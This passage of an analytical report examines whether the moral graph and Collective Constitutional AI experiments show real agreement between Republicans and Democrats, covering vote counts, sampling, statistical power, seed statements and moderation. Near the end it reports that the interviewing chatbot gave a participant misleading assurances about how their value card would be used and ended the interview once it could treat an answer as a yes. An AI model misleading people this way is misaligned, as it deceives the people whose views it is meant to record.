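The lack of cycles is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The institute had predicted that fights between groups would produce cycles, because each group would point the arrows toward its own values. But if Republicans consider A wiser than B and Democrats consider the reverse, their combined votes may produce a contested arrow, which gets dropped, or an arrow that follows whichever party has more voters on that story. Neither outcome is a cycle. The graph also has few places where a cycle could occur. Connecting 85 values without a closed loop takes 84 arrows, so if all the values are connected, only 16 arrows are left to close loops. Even three arrows that form a triangle and point in random directions make a cycle only a quarter of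 the time.

The most quoted figure is that 89 percent of participants thought the result was fair. After the graph was complete, participants saw their own value beside two neighboring values, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, however, Klingefjord and colleagues describe what seems to be the same 89 percent as people with a "less wise" value who endorse the winning value ahead of their own.

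The appendix version is a much stronger finding. Participants can consider a result fair and still think the wrong value won, but someone who endorses the winning value ahead of their own has changed their mind, or at least found something they like better. The main-text description also includes participants whose own value did well. It is safer to rely on because it explains what participants saw and what they were asked. Neither version gives separate figures for Republicans and Democrats.

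### The search for cross-party pairs

The institute's direct evidence about the parties is in a footnote to the original announcement. The institute searched the data for cases in which a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, and each judged a third value, C, wiser than their own. It reports "many instances" and treats them as confirmation that the two sides converge.

What such a search can establish is that these pairs of people exist. Suppose ten Republicans who chose A vote on the step from A to C, and ten Democrats who chose B vote on the step from B to C. Every Republican who accepts C forms a pair with every Democrat who accepts it, so the number of pairs is one count multiplied by the other:

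| Republicans who accept C | Democrats who accept C | Cross-party pairs | Majority in both parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 81 | Yes |
| 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18 | No |
| 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 | No |

In the second row, 80 percent of the Republicans reject the step to C, but the search still finds 18 pairs. In the third row, nearly everyone in both parties rejects C, and the search still finds a pair.

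An arrow could survive this too. Suppose that 20 Democrats also vote on the step from A to C, and 18 of them accept it. With the two Republicans, 20 of 30 voters accept the step, which is enough under the majority rule. The arrow might also pass the stricter rule. If the other ten voters all call C a parallel concern, nobody has voted for the opposite direction, and the entropy is 0.92 out of a maximum of 2. The graph would then record broad agreement that C is wiser than A, even though most of the Republicans asked disagreed.

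A sample of this size is bound to contain a few such pairs by chance. For example, 150 Republicans and 150 Democrats would form 22,500 cross-party pairs, so a coincidence with a 1 percent chance would occur about 225 times. The search also doesn't require A and B to be partisan. A Republican who chose discipline and a Democrat who chose a healthy family environment would qualify if both preferred curiosity. But two Republicans could also choose those two values and both prefer curiosity, and nobody would describe them as overcoming a political divide.

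A better test would compare cross-party pairs with same-party pairs. If a Republican and a Democrat who start from different values accept the same third value about as often as two Republicans or two Democrats do, party makes little difference, and the institute is right. If cross-party pairs agree much less often, the "many instances" are exceptions to a partisan split.

The institute published its query and the results, along with a data export and a description of its format. Its database must link votes to party, or the query could not have run. Anyone with the linked data could count each party's yes votes on every arrow. Most of these counts would be tiny, since 500 people judging three stories each can supply only about 15 votes per arrow. But combining all the stories would give hundreds of votes per party, enough to see whether Republicans accept the supposed gains in wisdom as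 often as Democrats do. Neither the announcement nor the 2024 paper includes this comparison.

Another team in the same grant program, Collective Dialogues, did report support by party. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), every policy guideline the team produced with US participants, including those on vaccine information, had over 72 percent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Similar support by party for each winning value in the moral graph would meet the first condition for genuine agreement, which a list of pairs cannot do.

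### The case for convergence

The institute still has a reasonable argument. It recruited a politically balanced sample and asked about subjects on which the parties are known to disagree, so a process that couldn't handle partisan disagreement would have had many chances to fail. Participants could also edit their cards and reject any step in a story.

The survey answers don't suggest that either party felt pushed into values it didn't hold. People in both parties overwhelmingly said that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they care about, and Republicans said so more strongly than Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to say that the process had clarified their thinking and that they would trust it to produce a wise chatbot. Large numbers in both parties gained respect for the other participants, though Democrats gained more. If the interviewer had been turning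 conservative convictions into liberal values cards, Republicans would probably have been less satisfied than Democrats.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use party labels. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was. The ratings didn't correlate with how well participants felt their values had been expressed.

This is good evidence that members of both parties accepted the process and recognized themselves in the cards. It is weaker evidence that they accepted each other's values. A Republican whose card is about faith and a Democrat whose card is about autonomy can both feel fully represented while thinking the other is mistaken. The survey question about values comes closest to measuring whether they accepted each other's values, because it covers the values people voted for as well as those they submitted, but it doesn't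 separate the two.

The parties probably also agreed on some of the winning values, since helping a confused person think through a decision and encouraging a child's curiosity are hardly partisan ideas. If someone counted the votes by party, it would not be surprising to find majorities in both parties for most of the arrows. Agreement is most uncertain on the values that touch on the dispute itself, such as autonomy and religious duty in the abortion scenario, and those values are the main reason the institute's claim is interesting.

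### The comparison with Polis

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two discussions on Polis, each with 300 participants from a sample equivalent to their own. One repeated the CCAI exercise with the first 25 of its seed statements. In the other, participants discussed how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl considering an abortion, with the first 25 chat responses from the moral graph experiment as seed statements.

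Klingefjord and colleagues then compared participants' answers to survey questions, such as whether their submissions captured what they care about and whether they trusted the process. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as agreement. MGE scored higher than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant.

People apparently found MGE more satisfying than Polis. This isn't very surprising, since they had spent about 15 minutes with a chatbot that asked about their lives and wrote up what they said, whereas Polis participants mostly vote on other people's statements. The result is useful if the aim is a process that the public will accept. But a more satisfying process doesn't necessarily produce more agreement, and the survey didn't measure how far apart the parties were under either method.

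The abortion run could have provided that measurement. The institute's main thesis is that people who disagree about policies and slogans agree about the values underneath. Polis participants voted on raw opinions about abortion, while MGE participants voted on values drawn from similar opinions. If the gap between Republicans and Democrats averaged, say, 40 points on the Polis statements and 5 points on the steps between values, the thesis would have strong support. Similar gaps on both would suggest that the interviews had changed the wording more than the disagreement. Klingefjord and colleagues published links to both Polis reports but did not make this comparison.

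### Moral graphs since 2024

A second graph could settle much of this, and the institute planned one. In 2023 it proposed a run with 100 questions instead of 3 and participants from around the world, and it needed $50,000 to do this. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already training a model on a new, larger moral graph.

The larger graph seems to have been synthetic. The Meaning Alignment Institute lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open-source model as funded and in progress on a page about its research. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for the same line of work, Klingefjord promised synthetic data, a trained model, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper. The final report on that page gives no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

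In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B* without an accompanying paper. The model is a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1, trained to consider explicit values when it answers difficult or harmful questions. Its developers generated synthetic training conversations, using a chain of prompts to work out what deserved attention in each situation. Since the values in its training data did not come from a vote, its behavior can't show what Republicans and Democrats would think of a chatbot trained on values they had chosen.

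Edelman and colleagues, writing with researchers from many universities in December 2025, still use the original experiment as their main example of this approach. They describe the wider family of methods as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Nobody appears to have published a larger moral graph built from human votes, or to have repeated the 2023 experiment with a new sample of Republicans and Democrats.

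## Checking who answered and whether their answers were settled opinions

Even a count of votes by party would mislead if the Republicans and Democrats who took part were unlike the rest of their parties, or if they pressed "agree" without having an opinion. Both are real possibilities in CCAI and in the moral graph experiment.

### How participants got in

The CCAI organizers invited only people who chose generative AI in both of two screening questions. The first was about topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and the options were the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections and none of these. The second was about news articles they had read in the last four months, and the options included generative AI, food, the US economy, social media and music.

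Huang and colleagues added the screen because pilots without it drew more spam, and other ways of educating participants about the topic had not solved the problem. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can hear of a product without reading about it or bringing it up with their families, so the screen probably excluded many of that 58 percent too.

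How much this matters depends on the views of the people who weren't asked. Suppose 40 percent of Republicans would have passed the screen, and 90 percent of those support a rule. Support among all Republicans could then be anywhere from 36 percent, if everyone else opposes the rule, to 96 percent, if everyone else supports it. For a rule about honesty, actual support is surely near the top of that range. Support for a rule about AI and human creativity is harder to guess, because people who avoid AI may have strong views on the subject.

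Screening for people who talk about chatbots with their families made it harder to draw conclusions about whole parties. But these people are more likely to have settled opinions about chatbots, so the screen also made it easier to believe that their answers were real opinions.

A new study would face less of a trade-off. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, the panel that supplied the moral graph's participants, and about 63 percent said they used ChatGPT at least weekly (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026).

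### Why matching the parties' shares is not enough

The moral graph's sample had the right share of Republicans, but those Republicans may not have been typical. The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel where people sign themselves up and choose which paid studies to do.

Suppose half of all Republicans trust institutions, and 90 percent of them support a rule, compared with 50 percent of the other half. Support among all Republicans is then 70 percent. If those who trust institutions are four times as likely to join a panel, they make up 80 percent of its Republicans, and 82 percent of the panel's Republicans support the rule. Recruiting more Republicans from the same panel, or giving each one more weight, leaves that figure at 82 percent.

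Trust seems to affect who answers surveys. According to Pew Research Center, people with more education and social trust have long been more likely to take part, and Republicans have become harder to represent as the party attracts less educated and, some analysts think, less trusting voters. Pew recruits its panel by contacting a sample of addresses rather than letting people sign up, but most households decline. In 2020, 9 percent joined in the most pro-Trump precincts, 8 percent in the most anti-Trump precincts and 11 percent everywhere else. If opt-in panels have the same tilt, they contain slightly too many people from politically mixed places, who may find it easier to agree.

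Pollsters usually repair an unbalanced sample by weighting, but they can only weight by things they know about the whole population. *Advanced Topics in Weighting*, a set of course notes, gives the example of low trust in institutions, which may lead people both to vote for Trump and to ignore pollsters, but which pollsters cannot weight by. The survey company SSRS says that weighting by party will not remove the bias if willingness to respond is related to opinions even among members of the same party.

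Nonresponse could also make a survey understate agreement between the parties. *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys* (2024) describes a 2019 survey designed to detect differences between people who respond and people who don't. Nonresponse may have inflated Trump's support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. Respondents like these would be further apart than their parties as a whole.

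In another analysis, covering 48 questions on political issues, Pew Research Center found that underrepresenting Republicans as badly as some 2020 election polls did would change the results by less than 1 percentage point on average. This is somewhat reassuring about samples with too few Republicans, but it doesn't tell us whether the Republicans who respond think like those who don't. It would take an extraordinary error to make minority support among Republicans look like 85 percent support, but not to hide a gap of 10 or 15 points between the parties.

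### Whether the respondents were people

More recently, researchers have begun to worry that some survey respondents are not people at all. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, calls the danger severe, and built a program that can answer surveys by itself. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a program that can complete one survey has not shown that it can keep up a panel account for months without detection. They also want researchers to treat people who get help from a chatbot as a separate problem. (One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

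The available counts of automated survey responses are low. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Fewer than 1 percent appeared to come from a program, compared with 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth company, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detector.

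Sehgal and colleagues have better evidence on how often participants get help from ChatGPT. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users and matched them to 712,930 Prolific submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, a period that includes the moral graph experiment. Participants had used ChatGPT for 1 percent of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. At that rate, about 5 of the moral graph's 500 participants would have used it.

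The true number may be higher, because people are more tempted to use a chatbot in a long written interview than on a rating scale. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, puts reported use at nearly one third in text-heavy crowd work. A participant who asked ChatGPT what ChatGPT should value would have contributed no information about Americans' views. Still, chatbot use seems unlikely to account for most of the agreement in 2023. Programs like Westwood's are a bigger concern for anyone who repeats the experiments now.

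### How few votes each party could supply

Even if participants are typical, attentive and human, their votes cannot reveal a gap between the parties if too few of them vote on each item. The calculations here are this report's own. CCAI's 38,252 votes on 275 statements average about 139 per statement. That is about 70 votes from each party if the sample was split evenly between two parties, or about 46 from each if a third of the participants were independents and the rest were split evenly.

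Suppose that 90 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans support a rule. The number of people that a study needs from each party to detect this gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

or about 200. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a gap where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of finding a real one.

The moral graph is much further from this number, with at most about 15 votes per arrow on average. If those votes were split evenly between two parties, each party would have cast about 7.

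| Votes from each party | Where this applies | Chance of detecting 90% against 80% | Margin of error on the gap if both parties are at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A typical arrow in the moral graph | Under 10% | About 37 points |
| 70 | A typical CCAI statement | 39% | About 12 points |
| 200 | A study of sufficient size | 81% | About 7 points |

With 70 votes from each party, a researcher would miss a 10-point gap more often than not, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the parties agree. With 7 votes from each, the finding would be worthless, because if six of seven Republicans accepted an arrow, the share of all such Republicans who would accept it could plausibly be anything from 42 percent to nearly 100 percent.

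Small numbers of votes also affect which CCAI statements became principles. If 139 votes divide in proportion to the two opinion groups, about 90 come from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. A statement that scored 0.72 on group-aware consensus then has a margin of error of about ±0.11. The cut-off and the median score were only about 0.02 apart, so chance helped to decide which statements near the cut-off became principles. The overall level of agreement is much more certain because it is based on all the votes.

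### Answering without an opinion

Converse's 1964 study suggested that many respondents had no opinion to report. According to later research that Ghafouri and colleagues summarize, some people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Well-informed people also answer without an opinion when a question is new to them, so CCAI's screen would not have removed every such answer.

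Surveys can reduce the problem by adding a "don't know" option, which shifts answers a good deal. Polis has one, labeled "Pass / Unsure". Huang and colleagues did not analyze which statements people passed on, but adjusting their polarization index for passes lowers its median from 0.25 to 0.23, which suggests that roughly one vote in twelve was a pass. Either most participants had an opinion on most statements, or they found it easier to agree than to admit they had none.

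It is very easy to agree with the statement "The AI should be honest." One voter has thought about honesty and cares about it. Another has no view but supposes the organizers want to hear support for honesty. A third agrees with whatever appears on the screen. Polis shows each statement by itself, without a competing rule or any mention of the rule's drawbacks, so these voters usually give the same answer and we can't tell them apart from their votes.

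The moral graph has a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote each story to make a change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so a participant with no view had an obvious answer.

One result from that experiment could be a sign of this. Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants picking wise values from a mixed list chose 38.2 percent of the cards written for their own scenario and 38.3 percent of those written for the other two. The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but people who picked any card that sounded nice would produce the same figures. The software had also selected cards similar to each participant's own, so the cards from other scenarios were not a random mix. Adding a few plainly irrelevant cards and checking whether people choose them just as often would help separate the explanations.

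Empty answers add noise to a comparison between parties and also make the parties look more alike. Suppose that half the people in each party have no opinion on a rule and that 90 percent of those people press agree. Among people who do have an opinion, 95 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans support the rule. The published figures would be 92.5 percent for Democrats and 77.5 percent for Republicans, a gap of 15 points instead of 30.

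### What happens when people rate the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for empty and unstable answers in two datasets that developers can use to train or test chatbots. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Both datasets include pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in about a fifth of these pairs.

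The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had scored exactly the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into the four types of response in their theory:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example, with the same person's scores | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
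| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet firm | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 2% |

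These shares describe only the inconsistent answers, so they do not mean that 57 percent of all ratings are empty.

PluriHarms compared the harm scores given to requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. About 71 percent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a score of 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to another.

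The less consistent half of the raters also tended to see less harm, scoring requests about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. This shows that unstable answers don't always cancel out. But some close verdicts would have changed if the researchers had dropped the same number of raters at random. And a rater who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so raters like this would by themselves link consistency with high harm scores.

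Ghafouri and colleagues list the principles behind constitutional AI among the things that rest on human judgments that may not be stable. They also say that comparing two concrete replies can be a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences. If so, CCAI's voters had the harder task. However, neither dataset contains votes on principles, so the 18.6 percent is not an estimate of how many CCAI principles would change.

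Their results on values are also milder than their general argument. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes, but of the four on value-laden topics, three counted as constructed preferences and one as genuine. This is partly because the researchers reserved the label "non-attitude" for content on which they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference. Still, the results suggest that when a vote on an AI principle doesn't reflect a settled opinion, the voter typically has something in mind. They may have several considerations and answer according to whichever comes up first.

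They also found that demographic and ideological variables explained almost none of the differences in how consistent people were. If that holds for votes on principles, empty answers are about equally common in both parties. They would then shrink the gap between Republicans and Democrats, as in the example above, and not just distort one party's figures.

### The statements that participants rejected

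A defender of CCAI can reply that its participants quite often rejected statements, including "AI should not give advice" and "AI should have emotion". People who agree with everything would have accepted both.

This is a good reply, and the scores also put a limit on how many people could have simply agreed with everything. The lowest group-aware consensus score, 0.04, means that at most 20 percent of one of the groups agreed with that statement, so people who agree with everything made up no more than about a fifth of that group. Even with a full fifth removed, a statement with 85 percent support in the group would still have the support of 81 percent of the rest, so such people cannot have produced the consensus.

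A more selective kind of yes-saying is harder to rule out. Someone may reject a chatbot with emotions because the idea is strange, and still agree without much thought that a chatbot should show "a knowledge of boundaries". Suppose again that half the voters have no opinion on a rule like that, and that 90 percent of them agree with it. If 85 percent of all voters agree, then 80 percent of those with an opinion support the rule. That is still a large majority, but more than half of the agree votes come from people with no opinion.

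Votes on the two opposing statements about the common good and individual liberty, which failed for lack of consensus between the opinion groups, can also help check whether answers were settled opinions. If one group favored the common good and the other favored liberty, people were expressing real and opposed views. But one group may instead have agreed with both statements more often than the other did. Polis groups people by how they vote, so it could separate people who readily agree with almost any statement from more selective voters. The published votes would show which happened. They would also show how many individuals agreed with both statements, which is the closest the data come to a direct measure of acquiescence.

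### Tests that would settle the matter

Further analysis of the old votes can't directly test whether participants' opinions were settled, because nobody voted on the same statement twice. A new study would need only 200 Republicans and 200 Democrats if every participant voted on all 75 principles in the Public constitution. If each person cast only 38 votes, as in CCAI, it would need about 800 people in total. Testing 75 principles at the usual 5 percent level would produce about four false alarms even if the parties were identical, so the researchers should report the size of every gap with its margin of error and not just count the significant ones.

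With a random sample, the researchers could ask about familiarity with AI and trust in institutions instead of screening for them. If Republicans with little trust in institutions or no interest in AI supported the principles about as much as other Republicans did, there would be much less reason to worry about who joins panels.

*Repeat interviews* would test whether the opinions last. The researchers would put the same principles to the same people a month or so later. High agreement can make people look consistent even if their opinions aren't settled. If everyone answered at random with a 90 percent chance of agreeing with a principle, 82 percent would give the same answer both times. The people who disagreed the first time are more informative. If most of them disagree again, the question is measuring something stable, but if only about 10 percent do, their answers are no more consistent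 than chance.

*Reversed wording* would catch people who agree with statements out of habit, whom a repeat interview would miss because they would agree both times. A random half of each party would vote on "The AI should present both sides of a political dispute, even when the evidence favors one", and the other half on "The AI should not present both sides of a political dispute when the evidence favors one." If 90 percent agree with the first version, about 10 percent should agree with the second. If 40 percent do, the two figures add up to 130, and the extra 30 points are a sign of acquiescence or of people making up their minds as they read. Comparing the results by party would show whether Republicans and Democrats still share a view when expressing it means disagreeing with the statement.

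## Checking what the designers put in and took out

Even if every participant was typical of their party and held settled opinions, the designers decided which topics they were asked about. A town council that asks residents which of three parks to renovate won't learn from the votes that most of them wanted a library. This is *agenda-setting*. Whoever chooses the questions, which answers count and when to stop asking can shape the result without changing anyone's mind. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power both by winning open disputes and by keeping disputes from coming up.

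For the claim of bipartisan agreement, the question is whether other, equally reasonable choices would have turned up more disagreement between Republicans and Democrats.

### What happened to the seed statements

The CCAI organizers wrote 21 seed statements before voting opened. In pilots without seeds, participants had often misunderstood the task and proposed out-of-scope rules. Anthropic's Standard constitution inspired seven of the seeds. To make sure the set was varied, the organizers tagged seeds as, for example, promoting good behavior, avoiding bad behavior or being "potentially controversial".

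Huang and colleagues list the seeds and show how they merged similar statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives the 75 final principles. Comparing these documents shows which seeds survived, either as a principle of their own or as part of a merged one:

| Seeds | Number | Survived | Subjects of the seeds that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
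| Not tagged "potentially controversial" | 13 | 9 | Balance on political issues, professional advice, humanlike identity, obedience to the user |
| Tagged "potentially controversial" | 8 | 0 | Conspiracy theories, non-Western perspectives, marginalized communities, historical injustices, free speech, the common good, individual liberty, democracy |

Counting subjects instead of statements would add one survivor to each row, because other statements about political balance and conspiracy theories did get in. The pattern is strong by either count. When counting statements, the chance of all nine survivors coming from the 13 untagged seeds would be about 1 in 400 if the tag had made no difference.

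The organizers evidently knew which statements would divide people but put them to a vote anyway, and the statements fell short of the cut-off for group-aware consensus. A seed statement's failure doesn't always mean the parties disagree. Someone could vote against "The AI should act in support of democracy" because they don't want a chatbot to campaign for anything.

The seeds seem to account for a good deal of the disagreement in CCAI. *C3AI* includes reworded versions of the 20 statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. Judging by the wording, at least nine of the 20 most disputed statements were seeds, including at least seven of the eight tagged as controversial. Seeds made up only about 8 percent of the 275 statements. (They were available from the start, so if the ranking used numbers of votes and not percentages, they had an advantage. At least four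 seeds are also among the 20 most popular statements.)

The organizers deserve credit for including contentious seeds, since the vote would have looked slightly more harmonious without them. But the overall level of consensus has no correct value, because it depends on how many contentious statements they chose to write, and there is no correct number to write. Suppose the eight tagged seeds had an average score of 0.3. Leaving them out would have raised the average for all statements from 0.64 to 0.65, while writing 80 like them instead of eight would have lowered it to 0.57.

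The organizers also chose the controversies. Four of the tagged seed statements are things a progressive might say, about non-Western perspectives, marginalized communities, historical injustices and the common good. Two sound more conservative, about free speech and personal responsibility. None of them mentions abortion, guns, immigration or religion.

Readers can also mistake seeds for the public's own ideas. In their original announcement, Huang and colleagues give examples of public principles that resemble Anthropic's. The first is about respecting "the human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination." Participants endorsed this principle, but the organizers had written it as a seed, inspired by the Standard constitution. Five of the seven seeds with that origin reached the Public constitution, compared with four of the other 14, so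 some of the overlap between the two documents came from the seeds. *C3AI* makes a similar slip when it describes its 40 statements as sourced directly from the public.

### What the organizers' reply answers

Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably didn't make a material difference. The final pool had 275 statements, and only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds than other people's submissions.

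There is good evidence that the organizers did not write the constitution themselves. The nine surviving seeds contributed to nine of the 75 principles, or 12 percent. In five of those cases, participants had submitted something similar, such as "AI should not encourage racism", so the idea would have been there anyway. The other four principles came from seeds alone. They concern threats and aggression, human rights, torture and slavery, and giving information without being confident in it. Participants may well have submitted those ideas too, since moderators removed duplicates.

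It is a weaker answer to the worry that the seeds influenced what participants wrote. The organizers added seeds because examples change what people submit. They also modified Polis so that participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, or vote on everything available if there were fewer than 30. The first participants therefore had to vote on all 21 seeds before writing anything, and their statements then served as examples for later participants.

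Nearly all the seeds describe general traits or norms, and none is about how the chatbot should handle a particular political dispute. Most of the participants' statements that became principles are just as general. People who are asked for "rules for our AI Chatbot" might write general ones even without seeing examples. But if the seeds had included "The AI should tell users where to get an abortion" and "The AI should encourage users to continue a pregnancy", participants might have submitted more rules like these, and the voting would probably have looked more partisan.

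### What the moderators removed

The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated participants' 1,127 submissions, cutting them to a final pool of 275 statements using criteria that it and Anthropic had set in advance. It removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or badly phrased. Where possible, it rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

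Few people would object to most of these criteria. The more debatable one covers rules that the organizers considered technically infeasible, or that concerned the product's abilities rather than its values. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution is only used to train a model to choose between replies, which doesn't give it a way to contact the police. They also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI.

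The moderators were right that training couldn't implement these rules as written. But the first rule also expresses a value, that stopping crime can matter more than a user's privacy, and a chatbot could follow a version of it, for example by urging users to report a crime they mention. Republicans and Democrats might well disagree about that. Two examples don't establish a pattern, and the organizers disclosed them voluntarily to be open about their decisions.

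The moderators also let through some principles that seem to fail the same test. One favors the response that is "as smart as possible", which is about ability. Another favors responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement", although choosing between replies can't give a model the ability to learn from its conversations. When Huang and colleagues asked both finished models whether they could learn new things, the Standard model said it couldn't, but the Public model said it was designed to learn continuously, an answer they link to this principle.

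How much this matters depends on what was in the roughly 850 removed submissions, and neither of the organizers' accounts gives the number removed for each reason. If nearly all were spam or repetition, moderation hardly affected the result. If one in ten was a contentious rule that would have scored 0.3, keeping those rules would have lowered the average score from 0.64 to about 0.56.

Even deciding what counts as a duplicate can change the outcome. A seed statement that the AI should take care to be even-handed about political controversies missed the cut-off and seems to be among the 20 most disputed statements. A participant's statement in favor of "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum" passed and helped to form a principle. A stricter moderator might have deleted the participant's version as a duplicate, and the pool would then have seemed to contain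 less agreement about political balance than it did. The difference in support also shows how sensitive these votes are to wording.

After the vote, the organizers merged similar winning statements, so participants never voted on some of the principles in their final form. This is harmless when the originals mean the same thing, but it could hide a disagreement when one of them goes further. Principle 55 calls for acceptance of "all different types of people", including people of different races, religions and sexual orientations. A conservative who supports a general statement about accepting people might hesitate over a specific one about sexual orientation. Huang and colleagues meant to show which three statements they merged into this principle, but their table mistakenly repeats two statements about asking users for clarification, so finding the originals would require going back to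 the published data.

### What one interview left out

Much of the agenda-setting in the moral graph experiment happened during the interviews, where Klingefjord and colleagues had their chatbot look for values beneath slogans and rules. The one interview they publish in full is with a Christian who opposes abortion. A language model had rated this person's first message the most ideological in the abortion scenario, so the interview is a hard case and probably not typical.

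The participant first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. They said that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that abortion would be murder. The chatbot said that the participant seemed to see life as sacred, and asked for a personal story. Over six rounds of questions, the participant recalled that they had thought they were pregnant in college and would have chosen an abortion then. They had since matured in their faith, stopped being pro-choice and learned to look to the Bible for guidance.

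The chatbot asked about the participant's past and feelings, but never about the unborn child. One of its standard strategies is to ask what good thing a rule is there to protect. It didn't ask that here, though the answer would surely have been the child's life. It then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. It doesn't mention the child, whose life was the participant's main reason for opposing the abortion.

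The participant liked the card but wanted it to apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to the participant and wouldn't guide interactions with all users, and asked whether they would be satisfied with it as it was. The participant said no. The chatbot then asked whether the card was accurate for only their own interactions with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," the participant answered, and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value.

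The chatbot's assurances were misleading. It had opened the interview by asking how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's, and the card went into a shared graph meant for training a model that many people would use. The card isn't limited to Christians, so as written it would have ChatGPT help a Muslim adhere to Islam, which the participant had objected to in three consecutive replies. The interview ended as soon as the participant gave an answer that the chatbot could treat as a yes.

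In this part of the graph, voters preferred "Faith-anchored personal growth" to "Religious Adherence". The preferred value has ChatGPT consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. "Don't do it" had first become help with following one's religion, and then help with following one's conscience. A pro-choice Democrat could easily accept the last version, but the paper doesn't report whether the participant accepted it.

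Klingefjord and colleagues present these steps as a success, because each made the value less ideological and so protected the graph from political rhetoric. But their test for ideology is not neutral on abortion. They instructed the model that rated first messages to treat a response as ideologically driven if it contains "strong normative judgments about the lives of others". Telling the girl that abortion is wrong makes such a judgment, while telling her the choice is hers need not. The researchers used this test only to analyze the first messages, but it suggests that the steps they counted as removing ideology could remove more from one side than from the other.

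There are arguments for the designers' policy, but they aren't evidence that this participant agreed with it. A public chatbot probably shouldn't tell a frightened girl that she would be committing murder, and a rule that works for people of every religion may well be better than the one the participant wanted.

The researchers' main defense is that participants could keep editing a card until they were satisfied. In this interview, the participant asked for a change and the chatbot didn't make it. One failure among 500 participants would be trivial, and most said the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they care about. It would help to know how many participants asked for changes and how often the chatbot made them.

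### How similar cards became one

The first card on a subject could also set the wording for everyone who came later. The pool of accepted cards started empty, and each new card joined it unless a language model judged that an existing card expressed the same value. In that case, the software showed the participant the existing card.

The written rules for merging cards were strict. Two cards could be merged only if each author would feel fully represented by the other's card and both would regard any remaining difference as an oversight. But the authors never discussed the differences, and a language model predicted what they would say. A model that gives too little weight to a religious or political distinction could treat it as an oversight.

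Ninety-five percent of participants felt the merged card represented them well, which is reassuring because a card that badly misrepresented people should have drawn more complaints. However, participants whose cards were merged apparently judged the replacement without first seeing the card written from their own interview, so they couldn't tell what had been lost. People also tend to accept agreeable general descriptions of themselves, which is why horoscopes often seem accurate.

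To interpret the 95 percent figure, researchers could show some participants the card that the software matched to their interview and show others a card drawn at random from the same scenario. If only 40 percent felt well represented by a random card, the matching would be making a large difference, whereas 85 percent would mean that most of the cards are easy to like.

### How the stories favor one value

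GPT-4 used the merged cards to write the stories. For each pair of values, it first worked out what both were really about, what had become clearer about the first, and how each of its criteria should change. It then wrote the story in the voice of someone who had moved from the first value to the second.

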